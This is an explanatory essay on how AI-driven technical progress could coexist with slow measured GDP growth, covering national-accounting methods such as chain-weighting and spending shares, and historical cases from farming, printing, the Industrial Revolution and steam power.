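# Rapid AI Progress with Low GDP Growth: Mechanisms, Historical Cases and Evidence

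## What would it mean for growth to explode while GDP grows slowly?

Artificial intelligence could transform technology, science and daily life while measured gross domestic product (GDP) grows by only a few percent a year. GDP is the market value of what a country produces in a given period. Governments and economists treat its growth, adjusted for inflation, as the main sign of economic progress, and many people who forecast the effects of AI do too. It is unclear whether GDP growth would reflect such a large transformation, and if not, why.

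Writers on the subject usually define an economic explosion by GDP, so an explosion with slow GDP growth seems at first to be a contradiction. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) defines "explosive growth" as growth of at least 30% a year in gross world product, which is GDP for the whole world. World output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900 and doubles every 20 to 30 years; at 30% it would double every two or three. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) keeps the 30% threshold but requires world output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, which excludes recoveries from a crash. If a disaster cut output from 100 to 60 and it then rose to 90, growth in the second year would be 50%, but output would still be below its earlier peak. The paper also specifies that output means the figures that competent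 statistical agencies would publish, with new products included. If machines cured most diseases while the agencies reported 3% growth, that would not count as explosive growth under this definition, and any explosion would have been in something other than GDP.

Compounding makes the gap between ordinary and explosive rates much wider than the annual figures suggest.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after 25 years (start = 1) |
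|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.6 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 10.8 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | about 700 |

The top row is familiar. Davidson's full report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, puts growth in output per person in the leading economies at about 2% a year for the past 150 years. The bottom row is hard to picture. Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, points out in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026) that 25 years of 30% growth would open a wider gap than the one between bare subsistence and a middle-class life today.

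The typical economist doesn't expect explosive growth, even if AI advances quickly. The survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* described a "rapid" scenario in which AI systems surpass human performance on many cognitive and physical tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, economists gave this scenario an average probability of 14% of being the closest match to the world of 2030. They forecast US growth of 3.5% a year under this scenario, compared with 2.5% when no scenario was assumed. By 2050 the extra point would make the US economy 25% larger, at $54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion. Growth of 3.5% could mean that AI had changed little outside a few industries, or that it had changed nearly everything in ways that GDP barely reflects.

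Davidson closely links explosive GDP growth to technological progress. Ten years' worth of improvement in housing, medicine and software would arrive in one. At that pace, the electrification of Britain and the United States, which ran from about 1880 to 1950, would have taken seven years, and going from the first commercial mobile phone to billions of smartphones would have taken about four. Davidson allows for some fields to advance more slowly (fundamental physics might go no faster than now) as long as the total grows ten times as fast. If output grew at 30%, then, technical change would look very fast. This does not show that very fast technical change would make output grow at 30%, which needs a separate argument.

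### Technology, output and welfare

The two claims are easy to confuse because "growth" can refer to what people know how to make, to what they produce and sell, or to how well they live. A hypothetical example shows how far these can diverge.

Suppose a country of 50 million people has a GDP of $1 trillion. Each year a million of them catch a disease, and hospitals treat every patient for $20,000, which adds up to $20 billion, or 2% of GDP. Then a laboratory discovers a pill that prevents the disease. Every resident takes one a year, and each pill costs $10. The country now spends $500 million a year on pills and nothing on treatment.

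This large medical advance keeps a million people a year from falling ill, but it doesn't raise GDP. Spending on the disease falls by 97.5%, which saves households $19.5 billion. If the doctors and nurses who treated these patients stand idle, GDP falls by almost 2%. If they find other work of equal value, and households spend the savings on what that work produces, GDP returns to $1,000 billion.

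AI could produce many cases of this kind. Coyle and Poquiz (2025) write in *Making AI Count* that when chatbots sort patients accurately by urgency, recorded output may fall even though patients do as well as before or better. They expect the same when AI removes scheduling and administrative work that used to add to GDP. They treat this as a likely short-run effect, since the freed resources may eventually raise total output, much as the nurses in the invented country may find other jobs.

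Output can also grow faster than welfare. An economy that put most of its new capacity into weapons would grow rapidly without making its residents better off, and Davidson notes that explosive growth would not necessarily be good.

Trammell points out that GDP does correlate with prosperity in three kinds of comparison: between countries at one time, between good and bad years in one country, and between one century and the next. But to answer questions about AI, we need to compare possible futures with different inventions, and Trammell thinks the correlation is weak there. A country with the pill and an otherwise identical country without it could report the same GDP, even though everyone would rather live in the one with the pill.

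### How statisticians measure output

Whether the pill shows up in the figures depends on accounting rules, which in the United States come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). Under these rules, GDP includes only final goods, which go to their last user, and leaves out intermediate goods, which other producers use up. A car's price already covers its tyres, so adding the tyre maker's sales to the car maker's would count the tyres twice. In 2012, total sales and other output of all US industries came to $29.2 trillion, while GDP was $16.3 trillion. Much of AI's work is intermediate. When a law firm pays for an AI service, the payment is not a separate item in GDP, and the service adds to GDP only through what the firm sells to its clients.

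Nominal GDP values this output at the prices of the year it was produced. Real GDP removes the effect of price changes, using a price index called the deflator. If nominal GDP rises by 6% and prices by 4%, real GDP has grown by about 1.9% (1.06 divided by 1.04). Since BEA treats better quality as greater quantity, a laptop that costs the same as last year's but is twice as good should appear in the deflator as a laptop at half the price. Measured real GDP therefore depends heavily on the judgement of the people who build price indexes.

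Statisticians might treat the pill as a new product unrelated to hospital care. The lost treatments then cancel out the extra output elsewhere, and real growth is roughly zero. Or they might treat the pill and hospital care as two ways of buying relief from the disease, the price of which has fallen from $20,000 to $500 a case. A million people still get that relief, so the $19.5 billion of new output elsewhere counts as a net gain, and real GDP rises once, by about 2%. Even with this more generous method, ending the disease adds only as much to GDP as a year of ordinary growth, because each good counts roughly in proportion to its share of spending.

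Other gains never reach the deflator because they lie outside the production boundary, the rule that decides which activities count as production. BEA leaves out housework, do-it-yourself projects and the care of family members, partly because these activities have little effect on the rest of the economy and including them would make the accounts less useful for tracking booms and recessions. It does include an estimate of the rent that homeowners would pay if they were tenants, even though no money changes hands, so that GDP does not change when a family buys the house it used to rent. Government services such as schooling and policing have no market price, so BEA values them at what they cost to provide. If AI helped a state school teach twice as well on the same budget, an account based on cost would show no change.

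Even for goods that people buy, GDP counts the price they pay, not the benefit they get. Consumer surplus is the difference between the most buyers would have paid and what they did pay. If each resident of the invented country would pay up to $1,000 a year to be free of the disease, then each gains a surplus of $990 from a $10 pill. The total surplus is $49.5 billion, which is equivalent to nearly 5% of GDP but isn't included in it.

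National accountants routinely warn against reading GDP as a direct measure of wellbeing, but people do so anyway, according to the United Nations' *National accounts and measures of wellbeing and sustainability*, a draft chapter for the 2025 edition of the international accounting rules.

Productivity statistics are another way to look for technical progress, but they start from the same output figures. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) defines labour productivity as real output divided by hours worked. It rises when technology improves, but also when workers get more equipment. Total factor productivity (TFP) accounts for equipment too, because it is real output divided by BLS's measure of combined inputs. Its growth is the part of output growth that growth in measured labour and capital does not explain. If output grows by 3% while hours grow by 1% and combined inputs by 2%, labour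 productivity rises by about 2% and TFP by about 1%. Economists often read TFP as a measure of technology, but it also includes whatever the input figures miss, such as workers' education and experience, as BLS notes. It can also miss technology altogether. In the invented country, if statisticians treat the pill as an unrelated product and the hospital staff find equally valuable work, output and inputs stay the same, so TFP does not rise in the year of the discovery.

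### Four explanations of low measured growth

Suppose AI advances very fast while real GDP keeps growing at 2% or 3% a year. This could have four explanations, each with different implications for how people would live.

One possibility is that essential tasks stay scarce. An AI system that designs a thousand promising drugs a week will add few treatments if each drug still needs years of trials in human patients. Davidson accepts that people could become the bottleneck if discovering or using new ideas still required them for some essential step. Erdil and Besiroglu, who put the odds of explosive growth this century at about even, also cite earlier models in which growth stays limited despite almost complete automation, because the few remaining tasks are essential and hard to improve. In that case, slow GDP growth would accurately reflect that people have remarkable machines but not much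 more of what they want.

Spending may instead move to goods whose output grows slowly. If machines made food, clothing and films almost free, households would not keep buying more of them. They would spend their money on whatever was still expensive, perhaps a house by the sea or a seat at a live concert. Statisticians could record every price and quantity correctly and still report slow growth, because slow-growing goods would now make up most of what people bought. Trammell calls this the "deep issue" with real GDP and argues that better data collection cannot remove it, because it arises from how people change the way they divide their spending as they get richer. On this account, low growth is not a sign of hardship.

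The two explanations can look alike because both involve scarcity, but one of Trammell's examples helps to separate them. In it, a government bans the renting of beaches. If spending on beaches was holding the average down, real GDP growth would take off again, even though people would be worse off without the beaches. If the scarce thing were a raw material that factories needed, a ban would not raise growth, because the shortage limits production itself.

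The gains may instead be real but unpriced or mismeasured. They may fall outside the production boundary, as free software and better home cooking do, or inside it while the deflator misses an improvement in quality. Only the missed quality is an error by the accounts' own standards. The accounts leave out housework deliberately, which misleads only people who treat GDP as a measure of welfare. Coyle and Poquiz accordingly describe the gap between output and welfare as a known limitation of GDP, not a productivity paradox. Trammell classes most of these problems as "mere measurement issues". Surveys could in principle value a free product by asking people how much money they would accept to give it up, and similar methods could extend to health or leisure. This is the only one of the four explanations that is wholly about measurement and that better statistics could eliminate.

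Finally, the gains may arrive late. People can know how to make something long before they have built the factories, trained the staff and changed the regulations needed for its wide use, and until then there is little extra output to measure. The delay is mostly in the economy itself, but the statistics can add to it. Coyle and Poquiz expect official figures to show a transformation only after long lags, because agencies must first update their categories and surveys. Unlike the other explanations, delay implies that GDP growth will eventually pick up. Trammell finds it entirely plausible that slow adoption and internationally coordinated regulation would hold growth back for two or three decades even after machines could do every job, and for most of that time economists could not tell from GDP figures alone whether they were seeing a delay or a permanent bottleneck.

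## Why does a product that becomes very cheap add so little to real GDP?

Each good counts towards real GDP growth in proportion to its spending share, the fraction of total spending that goes to it. If an economy produces n goods, then

g = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ

where g is the growth of real GDP, g₁ is the growth in the quantity of the first good and s₁ is its spending share. The shares add up to one. In an example from Trammell, a good takes 20% of consumer spending, so producing 1% more of it adds 0.2% to real consumption.

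Prices enter this formula only through the shares. People usually buy more of a product when it becomes cheaper, and its share depends on how much more they buy. If the price halves and they buy twice as much, they spend the same amount and the product keeps its share. If they buy only 50% more, they spend 25% less, and the product's weight in future growth shrinks. A product that becomes very cheap therefore adds little to growth if people run out of uses for it while the price is still falling. If they keep finding new uses, its share can hold steady or rise.

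### Apples and brass

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, wrote a widely read version of the argument that GDP hides technological revolutions. In *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021), Wentworth asked why US real GDP has grown only about sixfold since 1960, when an ordinary desk now holds a laptop, noise-cancelling earbuds and a phone with maps of most of the world. Wentworth guessed that the equivalent of any one of these would have cost at least a hundred times an average annual income in 1960, if anyone could have made it. By that reckoning, GDP should have grown by a factor of hundreds.

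To explain the gap, Wentworth imagined an economy that produces only apples and brass. A new technique cuts the price of brass by a factor of ten, and people buy five times as much.

| | Apple price | Apples | Brass price | Brass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | $1 | 3 | $1 | 3 |
| Year 1 | $1 | 3 | $0.10 | 15 |

At year 0 prices, output rises from $6 to $18, a factor of 3. At year 1 prices, it rises from $3.30 to $4.50, a factor of only 1.36. The quantities are the same in both calculations, but brass has much less weight at its new price. Wentworth argued that statisticians value output at recent prices and keep moving the reference year forward, so anything that has become very cheap is retroactively left out of measured growth. Real GDP would then mostly track the goods that technology has changed least.

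The official US figures are calculated differently, as Wentworth acknowledges in a disclaimer. They use chain-weighting, as does the graph showing sixfold growth. For each pair of neighbouring years, BEA calculates growth once at the earlier year's prices and once at the later year's. It then takes the geometric mean of the two, known as the Fisher index, and multiplies the annual results together to get growth over longer periods. For apples and brass, this gives √(3 × 1.36), or about 2.02, so measured real GDP would roughly double in a year.

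Calculating with spending shares gives nearly the same figure. Brass takes half of spending in year 0 and a third in year 1, an average of about 42%. Because the quantity change is so large, the share has to multiply its logarithm. This amounts to raising 5 to the power 0.42, which gives just under 2.

Chain-weighting also resolves the post's smaller complaint that real GDP is not really nominal GDP divided by inflation. In the example, nominal GDP falls by 25%, from $6 to $4.50, and the Fisher price index falls by 63%. Dividing 0.75 by 0.37 gives 2.02 again. *BEA's Chain Indexes, Time Series, and Measures of Long-Term Economic Growth* (Landefeld and Parker, 1997) lists this consistency as an advantage of the method, because the old fixed-weight indexes of output and prices did not multiply to nominal GDP.

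### Why the United States changed its method in 1996

Before 1996, BEA valued every year's output at the prices of a single base year, most recently 1987. In *Chain-weighting*, Charles Steindel (1995) of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York described a factory that could switch from making widgets to making computers with the same labour and materials. Computers cost more than widgets in 1987, but the two sold for the same price by 1995. If the factory switched to computers in 1995, GDP in 1987 dollars would rise entirely because of the choice of base year, even though the factory's output was worth no more than before.

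Computers turned this from a textbook curiosity into a practical problem. Between 1985 and 1995 the price index for computers and office machinery fell by an average of 11% a year, while real business spending on them rose by 20.9% a year. Whenever BEA moved the base year forward, computers lost weight and past growth shrank. The move from 1982 to 1987 prices alone took an average of 0.3 percentage points off annual growth for 1982–88. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, calculated how fast the US economy would have grown in 1998 under various base years:

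| Prices used | US real GDP growth in 1998 |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 4.5% |
| 1990 | 6.5% |
| 1980 | 18.8% |
| 1970 | 37.4% |

The chain-weighted figure was just under 4%. Whelan also doubted that the higher figures meant much. The computers made in 1998 would have been enormously valuable at 1992 prices, but firms would never have produced so many if prices had stayed at that level. The same objection applies to valuing today's phones at what one would have cost in 1960.

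Some critics disliked the change because it lowered measured growth for recent years, just when they believed high technology was speeding up the economy. Steindel replied that measured growth would also have fallen if BEA had kept the old method and moved the base year to 1992, and that keeping 1987 prices only to report higher growth was hard to defend.

Chain-weighting makes growth independent of the base year and preserves gains from the period when a product was still expensive. Suppose a product starts with 5% of spending. Its output grows by 30% a year for 50 years, its spending share falls by a tenth each year, and the output of everything else stays the same. Its output ends up about 500,000 times as large. Over the 50 years, GDP grows about 25,000-fold at the first year's prices, 0.03% at the last year's prices, and about 13% with chain-weighting. More than half of the chain-weighted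 growth comes in the first seven years.

The official figures therefore keep the growth they recorded while the product's share was larger, but they stop registering further gains once that share is tiny. Wentworth describes the same pattern, writing that under chaining, dramatic growth in one sector raises GDP growth for a few years, until prices have fallen far enough. Wentworth treats chaining as a qualification to the main argument and suggests that fixed prices are still standard in most places. According to a review posted below the post, one commenter replied that nearly all OECD countries, including Britain, Canada and Australia, had adopted chaining.

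The chain-weighted components of real GDP do not add up to the total, and treating them as if they did can badly overstate how much computers contribute to growth. Whelan gives the example of an analyst who subtracts real computer output from real GDP and concludes that computers added 1.7 percentage points a year to US growth in 1996–98, when the correct figure was 0.6.

Chaining also corrects only for shifts between broad categories of goods. Landefeld and Parker note that it does not correct errors in the detailed price indexes that BEA uses in the calculation, such as those that arise when shoppers switch from one kind of lettuce to another. If those indexes do not capture an improvement in quality, chaining does not add it back.

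Measured growth can even depend on which goods grow first. Suppose that growth in food output raises the share of spending on holidays, but growth in holidays does not raise the share spent on food. A country where food grows before holidays will then report more total growth than one where the order is reversed, even if both end up with the same amount of each. Trammell explains that chaining is sure to avoid this only if everyone has the same preferences and divides their budget in the same way however rich they become.

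### Did computing disappear from GDP?

A falling price does not always shrink a product's contribution to growth. In *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data*, a 2002 San Francisco Fed letter, the economist Chad Jones gave an example in which consumers always spend half their income on computers and half on oranges. Computer output grows by 10% a year and orange output stays the same. Computers become cheaper relative to oranges, but because their share of spending stays at half, they add 5 percentage points to chain-weighted growth every year.

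Computing has had a much smaller share of the US economy. Jones (2026) shows in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that information technology made up roughly 3% to 4.5% of US value added between 1985 and 2025. (Value added is what an industry sells minus the inputs it buys, so it only approximates the spending share in the formula.) Over a slightly longer period, by his count, the number of transistors a person carries around has grown by a factor of 100 million. He comments that computers are everywhere but "rapid price declines dominate". Business investment in computer equipment and software peaked at only around 4% of GDP, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*.

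A product with a small share of spending can still add noticeably to GDP growth if its output grows fast enough. US computer output grew by about 60% a year in 1996–98 and added 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, which implies that computers made up only about 1% of spending. Those 0.6 points were nearly a sixth of all US growth, which averaged 3.8% a year. This is hard to reconcile with Wentworth's statement that smooth GDP curves contain almost no information about the revolution in electronics. Computing's share of spending also didn't always fall when its price did. Whelan reports that information-processing equipment rose from 22% of US business spending on equipment in 1970 to 34% in 1998, while its price fell steeply.

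Adair Turner, a former chair of Britain's Financial Services Authority, makes a stronger claim in his Taipei Times essay *AI will not supercharge GDP growth* (2025): "The more powerful a technology, the more rapidly it disappears from measured GDP." He cites the economist Martin Feldstein's observation that the telecoms sector's share of GDP had hardly changed over three decades, even though smartphones had many thousands of times more processing power than the largest computers of the 1960s. He expects something similar in medicine, because a drug's price falls towards the cost of making it once the patent expires. In his most extreme example, AI helps to produce a drug by 2070 that gives everyone a hundred years of perfect health. The drug accounts for very little of world GDP because automated factories running on cheap fusion power make it for almost nothing.

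Turner's claim holds for the drug's share of current spending, but real GDP growth may still include some of the drug's contribution. If patients keep taking the same number of pills after the patent expires, the drug's contribution to growth is zero, not negative. Growth from the years when use of the drug was spreading at a high price stays in the chain-weighted total. As with the $10 pill in the invented country, GDP can also rise if the money patients save pays for extra output elsewhere. A drug that sells for almost nothing from its first day is a better example for Turner, because it never has a large share of spending. Which of these happens depends on how expensive a technology is while its use is growing and how much more of it people want as the price falls, not on how powerful it is.

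### Would an ocean of orange juice be an economic explosion?

Giving cheap goods little weight in GDP is arguably correct, because shoppers tend to buy a good until one more unit is worth no more to them than its price. If a unit of brass costs a tenth as much as an apple, an extra unit of brass is worth about a tenth as much as an extra apple to people who buy both. Counting the two equally would overstate the value of the extra brass.

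Trammell imagines the oceans turning into orange juice. They hold about 1.3 billion cubic kilometres of water, so at $2 a litre the juice would be worth more than 20 million times the world's annual output. But people could drink only a tiny fraction of it, and Trammell concludes that the world would be strange, with free orange juice for people near the beach, but its economy would not have exploded. He therefore rejects a return to calculating real GDP with fixed base-year prices, although he has deep doubts about real GDP itself.

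Ege Erdil, later a co-author of the 2023 paper on explosive growth, made a similar objection in the comments on Wentworth's post. Nobody today can buy wine made in 2058 at any price. In 2058 it will cost the same as ordinary wine, an infinitely large price cut that won't make the world seem strange. Erdil argued that prices measure the value of small changes well, and that real GDP puts more weight on a cheap good if people still badly want more of it. If demand grew fast enough as the price fell, the good that technology had changed most would dominate growth.

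Wentworth replied that he was concerned with what someone could learn from a graph of GDP, which is a different question from whether the weights correctly reflect value to consumers. He argued that if the price of a product falls by more than its consumption rises, the graph will look almost the same whether or not the revolution happened.

Both points can be true because the price of one more unit is a poor measure of the consumer surplus from all the units together. When a price falls gradually, chain-weighting captures part of this surplus because it counts the early units at the high prices people paid for them, but it cannot do so for a product that is almost free from the start.

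Wentworth later accepted in an update that GDP at 1960 prices would be no better a guide to how much life has improved. He still considered it the best GDP-like measure of how strange today's world would look to someone from 1960. Trammell, by contrast, tentatively suggests that real GDP growth may not be a bad measure of how fast the world feels as if it is changing, if people's spending roughly tracks their attention.

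### What smooth GDP says about progress in AI

Wentworth mainly argues that smooth GDP growth is almost no evidence about how AI will advance. US real GDP has grown remarkably smoothly through several technological upheavals, and some people infer that AI will also advance without a sudden jump. Wentworth once considered this fairly strong evidence, but came to think that GDP would look smooth even after an enormous leap, because statisticians would calculate it at prices from after the leap and something would surely remain hard to produce.

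This claim is too strong when GDP is chain-weighted. In the apples-and-brass economy, reported GDP would grow by 102% in the year of the discovery, because brass started with half of all spending. If brass had started with 1%, the same tenfold price cut and fivefold increase in output would have raised GDP by only 2.2%, about as much as an ordinary year of growth. A sudden leap in AI could be equally hard to see in GDP if it mainly improved products on which people spend little. The official figures would show it if it quickly increased the output of goods that account for much of people's spending.

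A smooth GDP curve is evidence that no sudden change has affected most of the economy. It is weak evidence about any single technology, because a huge advance in one field can add less to growth than a modest advance in every field. GDP grows by 5% if output of every good grows by 5%, but by only about 1% if output of a good with 2% of spending grows by 50% and other output stays the same.

Wentworth uses this to explain why US growth has slowed during the computer age. The explanation builds on the writer Jason Crawford's argument that rapid progress once reached nearly every major industry but has lately been concentrated in information technology. Between the 1830s and the 1960s, for example, American housebuilders adopted light timber frames, standard lumber sizes, plywood and indoor plumbing. Most new American homes are still built much as they were in the late twentieth century, and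 households spend far more on housing than on computers.

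## Did farming, printing, steam and railways speed up measured growth?

No government measured GDP while farming, the printing press, the steam engine or the railway was spreading. Economists have since reconstructed output for these periods from population estimates, wages, prices and factory surveys. Both the evidence and the reason growth looks slow differ greatly between cases.

### Farming and population

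Farming began in several parts of the world from about 10,000 BC. Rough estimates put the world's population at around 5 million then and around 200 million two thousand years ago. If most people in both periods had little more than they needed to survive, total output also rose about fortyfold. Over ten thousand years, that is growth of 0.04% a year. This was fast compared with growth in earlier foraging societies, but too slow to notice in a lifetime.

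Output per person hardly rose because population growth absorbed the gains. Suppose a village's land yields 100 tonnes of grain a year and feeds 100 people. A better crop raises the harvest to 150 tonnes. At first everyone eats more, so more children survive and the village grows. But the land is fixed, so the extra people have to share the same harvest, and the village stops growing when it reaches 150 people. Total output is then 50% higher than before the new crop, but output per person is back to one tonne.

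In a real village, extra workers would raise the harvest somewhat, so the population would have to grow more before the gain per person disappeared. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, cites an estimate that a 1% rise in population lowered real wages by about 0.7% in England before industrialisation. On that estimate, population growth of about 15% would cancel out a 10% rise in real wages.

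In *When Did Growth Begin?*, however, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) found that population growth pushed English wages down weakly enough for living standards to stay above their old level for long periods, even before the Industrial Revolution. Allowing for this effect, they estimated productivity from 1250 to 1870 and found no growth before 1600, then growth of about 2% a decade between 1600 and 1800.

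Of the four explanations of low measured growth, a real bottleneck fits farming best. Land was scarce, and better crops did not create more of it. The bottleneck held back output per person much more than total output, so income per person does not show most of what farming changed. Birth rates now tend to fall as countries grow richer, so population growth is unlikely to absorb the gains from AI as it absorbed the gains from farming.

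### Printing and the growth of cities

Johannes Gutenberg set up the first press with movable type in Mainz, Germany, around 1450, and by 1500 the price of books had fallen by two-thirds. The historian Fernand Braudel counted printing, artillery and ocean navigation as the three great technological revolutions of 1400–1800. Yet Dittmar (2011) reports in *Information Technology and Economic Change* that economists have found no evidence that printing raised national productivity or income per person. The economist Gregory Clark called its effect on the whole economy "unmeasurably small".

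The usual explanation is that people spent very little on books. If they spent a constant 0.1% of their income on them, a two-thirds fall in the price would have tripled the number they bought. Weighted by that 0.1% share, the increase would have raised real output by about 0.1% in total over 50 years. This estimate leaves out whatever people did better because they had read the books.

Dittmar looked for these wider effects by comparing cities. Printers had set up presses in 205 European cities by 1500, about one in nine of the historic cities in the countries covered. No income figures exist for most cities, so Dittmar used population instead. More people died in early modern cities than were born there, so a city could grow only by attracting migrants, who usually went where there was work and trade.

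Between 1500 and 1600, cities with early presses grew about 20 percentage points more than cities without them. Printers might have chosen promising places, so Dittmar controlled for size, universities, ports, navigable rivers, political status and other features. The advantage was still about 21%. In the century before 1500, the same cities had not grown significantly faster than others, in the statistical sense.

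A second method uses how printing spread. The recipe for casting metal type was a closely kept secret, and most early printers had trained in Mainz or learned from people who had. Cities near Mainz were therefore more likely to get a press, for reasons that had little to do with their prospects. Dittmar used only the differences in adoption predicted by distance from Mainz, and estimated that an early press made a city grow by 78% more over the century. Distances from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg had no significant effect.

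These results support a real effect on cities but leave its size very uncertain. The 78% estimate is imprecise and only just distinguishable from zero. Estimates of printing's share of all city growth in the sixteenth century range from 18% to 68% depending on the method, and they assume that cities with presses did not draw people away from other cities. Among the cities that Dittmar could follow from 1300 to 1800, ports account for most of the advantage, and inland cities gained little. This fits the study's account of how printing helped, since presses printed hundreds of manuals that taught merchants to calculate interest, convert currencies and keep accounts.

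The city results are consistent with the national ones. When a merchant's clerk moves from a village to a port, the port grows by one person, but national output rises only by the difference between what the clerk produces in the two places. Most Europeans lived in the countryside, so even large gains in a few dozen ports could have been too small to see in national figures. The English productivity estimates cannot show whether printing raised national growth, because only three English cities had presses by 1500. Growth in England began around 1600, but so much else had changed in the 150 years since Gutenberg that the timing is weak evidence about printing's effect.

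Printing is the least certain of the four cases. Cheaper books barely affected output because books were a small share of spending, and the wider benefits of printing may have taken time to appear. Even if someone had measured GDP at the time, it would have left out some benefits, such as the pleasure of reading.

### How British growth shrank

In 1960 the economist Walt Rostow described the British Industrial Revolution as a "take-off", and the growth estimates of the time seemed to support this. They showed British GDP growing by 1.1% a year between 1760 and 1800 and by 2.7% a year over the next three decades. In the 1980s and early 1990s, the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley revised the second figure down to 1.9%. Newer estimates, based on a 2015 reconstruction by Stephen Broadberry and colleagues, put it at only 1.6%. Crafts and Woltjer (2021), in *Growth accounting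 in economic history*, compare the three sets of figures, all in % per year:

| Period | GDP growth: old | GDP growth: Crafts and Harley | GDP growth: newer | TFP growth: old | TFP growth: Crafts and Harley | TFP growth: newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 1800–1830 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| 1830–1860 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.01 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

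The old figures had two main faults. They converted nominal GDP into real GDP with a price index that was not a proper GDP deflator, and they gave the cotton industry far too much weight in industrial output. Cotton was growing fast, so the extra weight inflated the estimate of industrial growth.

The revisions lowered estimated output growth, and most of that reduction came from lower TFP growth, because the estimates of labour, capital and land changed much less. In the newer figures for 1800–1830, GDP grew by 1.6%, of which capital contributed 0.56 percentage points, labour 0.65 and land 0.02, leaving 0.37 for TFP.

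TFP grew slowly despite James Watt's steam engine, Richard Arkwright's spinning machine and Henry Cort's method of refining iron, mainly because these inventions transformed industries that made up a small part of the economy. Crafts points out that even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13.4% of British workers. Farming and most services other than transport had changed little.

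Crafts and Woltjer report a breakdown by industry for 1780–1860 that shows the same thing. TFP grew by 1.2% a year in the modernised industries and by 0.3% in the rest of the economy. But the modernised industries produced only 29% of value added, so TFP in the whole economy grew by about 0.5% a year. Cotton accounted for about a quarter of that growth.

Cotton had little weight in GDP because the industry had started small. As a new industry expands, its weight can rise, and the same rate of progress can add more to GDP growth. This differs from a shift in spending towards slow-growing goods, where a good can lose weight because people already have enough of it.

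Incomes provide a check on the revised figures. Productivity gains have to end up as somebody's income, so TFP growth should also equal a weighted average of the growth in real wages, profit rates and land rents. For 1800–1830, Crafts estimated TFP growth at 0.54% a year from incomes and 0.38% from quantities. The estimates differ because the data are imperfect, and they are not fully independent because the two methods share some data, but both are far below the old figure of 1.45%. Labour received more than half of national income, and real wages grew too slowly to be consistent with rapid productivity growth.

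Population growth also hid some of the progress. Between 1770 and 1820, Britain's GDP per worker rose by only 15.9% and workers' real earnings by 11.6%. But the population grew by an average of 1.13% a year over the same period, up from 0.36% earlier in the century. The pre-industrial economy could have supported population growth of a little under 0.5% a year without a fall in wages. By the old relationship between population and wages, the extra people should have cut real wages by about 25%, so an increase of 11.6% was a considerable achievement.

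Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the faster output growth to the falling importance of land in production. As more people worked in factories and fewer on farms, the economy was less constrained by land, which had absorbed earlier gains.

### Steam's long delay

Steam power is a standard example of a general-purpose technology, one that many industries use and that prompts further inventions. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a general purpose technology*, estimated how much it contributed to the growth of British output per worker. The figures below, in percentage points a year, include both railways and stationary engines, such as those that drained mines and drove cotton mills:

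| Source of growth | 1760–1800 | 1800–1830 | 1830–1850 | 1850–1870 | 1870–1910 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More steam equipment per worker | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Better steam technology | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Total | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

The first row measures the effect of giving workers more equipment, calculated as the growth of steam equipment per worker times the share of national income that this equipment earned. In the working-paper version, *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003), steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year between 1800 and 1830, but steam engines earned only 0.4% of national income, so the effect was just under 0.02 percentage points a year.

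The second row shows TFP growth in steam power and railways, which Crafts inferred from falling costs. Running a one-horsepower engine for a year cost £33.50 in 1760 and £20.40 in 1800, before adjusting for inflation. Crafts multiplied the real saving per horsepower by the horsepower in use in 1800 and got 0.2% of GDP, or 0.005 percentage points a year over four decades.

Steam contributed most to growth about a century after Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. Early engines burned so much coal that water power remained cheaper for many users, and steam did not supply as much power as water until around 1830. A horsepower cost the same in 1830 as in 1800. High-pressure engines then cut coal use by more than half, but British textile mills could not run them economically until better boilers arrived in the 1840s. By 1870 the annual cost of a horsepower had fallen to £8. Railways grew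 faster and provided 0.16 of the 0.20 points that steam added to growth in 1830–1850.

Steam therefore fits the delay explanation well. Factories were slow to adopt it partly because the engine that would transform production for most users did not yet exist in 1800. Even at its peak, steam added less to annual growth than computers later did in the United States.

These estimates leave out any effect of steam on productivity elsewhere, for example if better engines allowed factories to organise work differently. Crafts argues that such effects were negligible before 1850, because inventors had first developed the main textile machines for other sources of power, and canals already connected the big industrial towns. The effects may have been larger later in the century, when improved engines gave steadier power and steamships lowered the cost of trade. Including them would probably strengthen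 the conclusion that steam's main effect came late.

The underlying data are a more serious problem. Bottomley (2024), in *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70*, argues that Britain used far more steam power than Crafts assumed. Estimates for 1870 rely heavily on a government survey of factories, which recorded 630 silk workers in Suffolk, while the census a few months later found 1,708. The survey also listed 1,523 foundry workers in Ipswich but only 167 in Suffolk, the county that contains it. Bottomley compiled a new list of engines in Suffolk and found much wider use of steam, especially in manufacturing.

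Bottomley also argues that water or wind could not always have replaced steam, even at a higher cost, because some industrial processes, even in a farming county, needed power that only steam could supply. This objection matters most for estimates that compare steam with water, such as G. N. von Tunzelmann's, which put the cost of replacing every stationary engine in 1800 at 0.2% of national income. It matters less for Crafts's growth figures, which compare newer steam engines with older ones.

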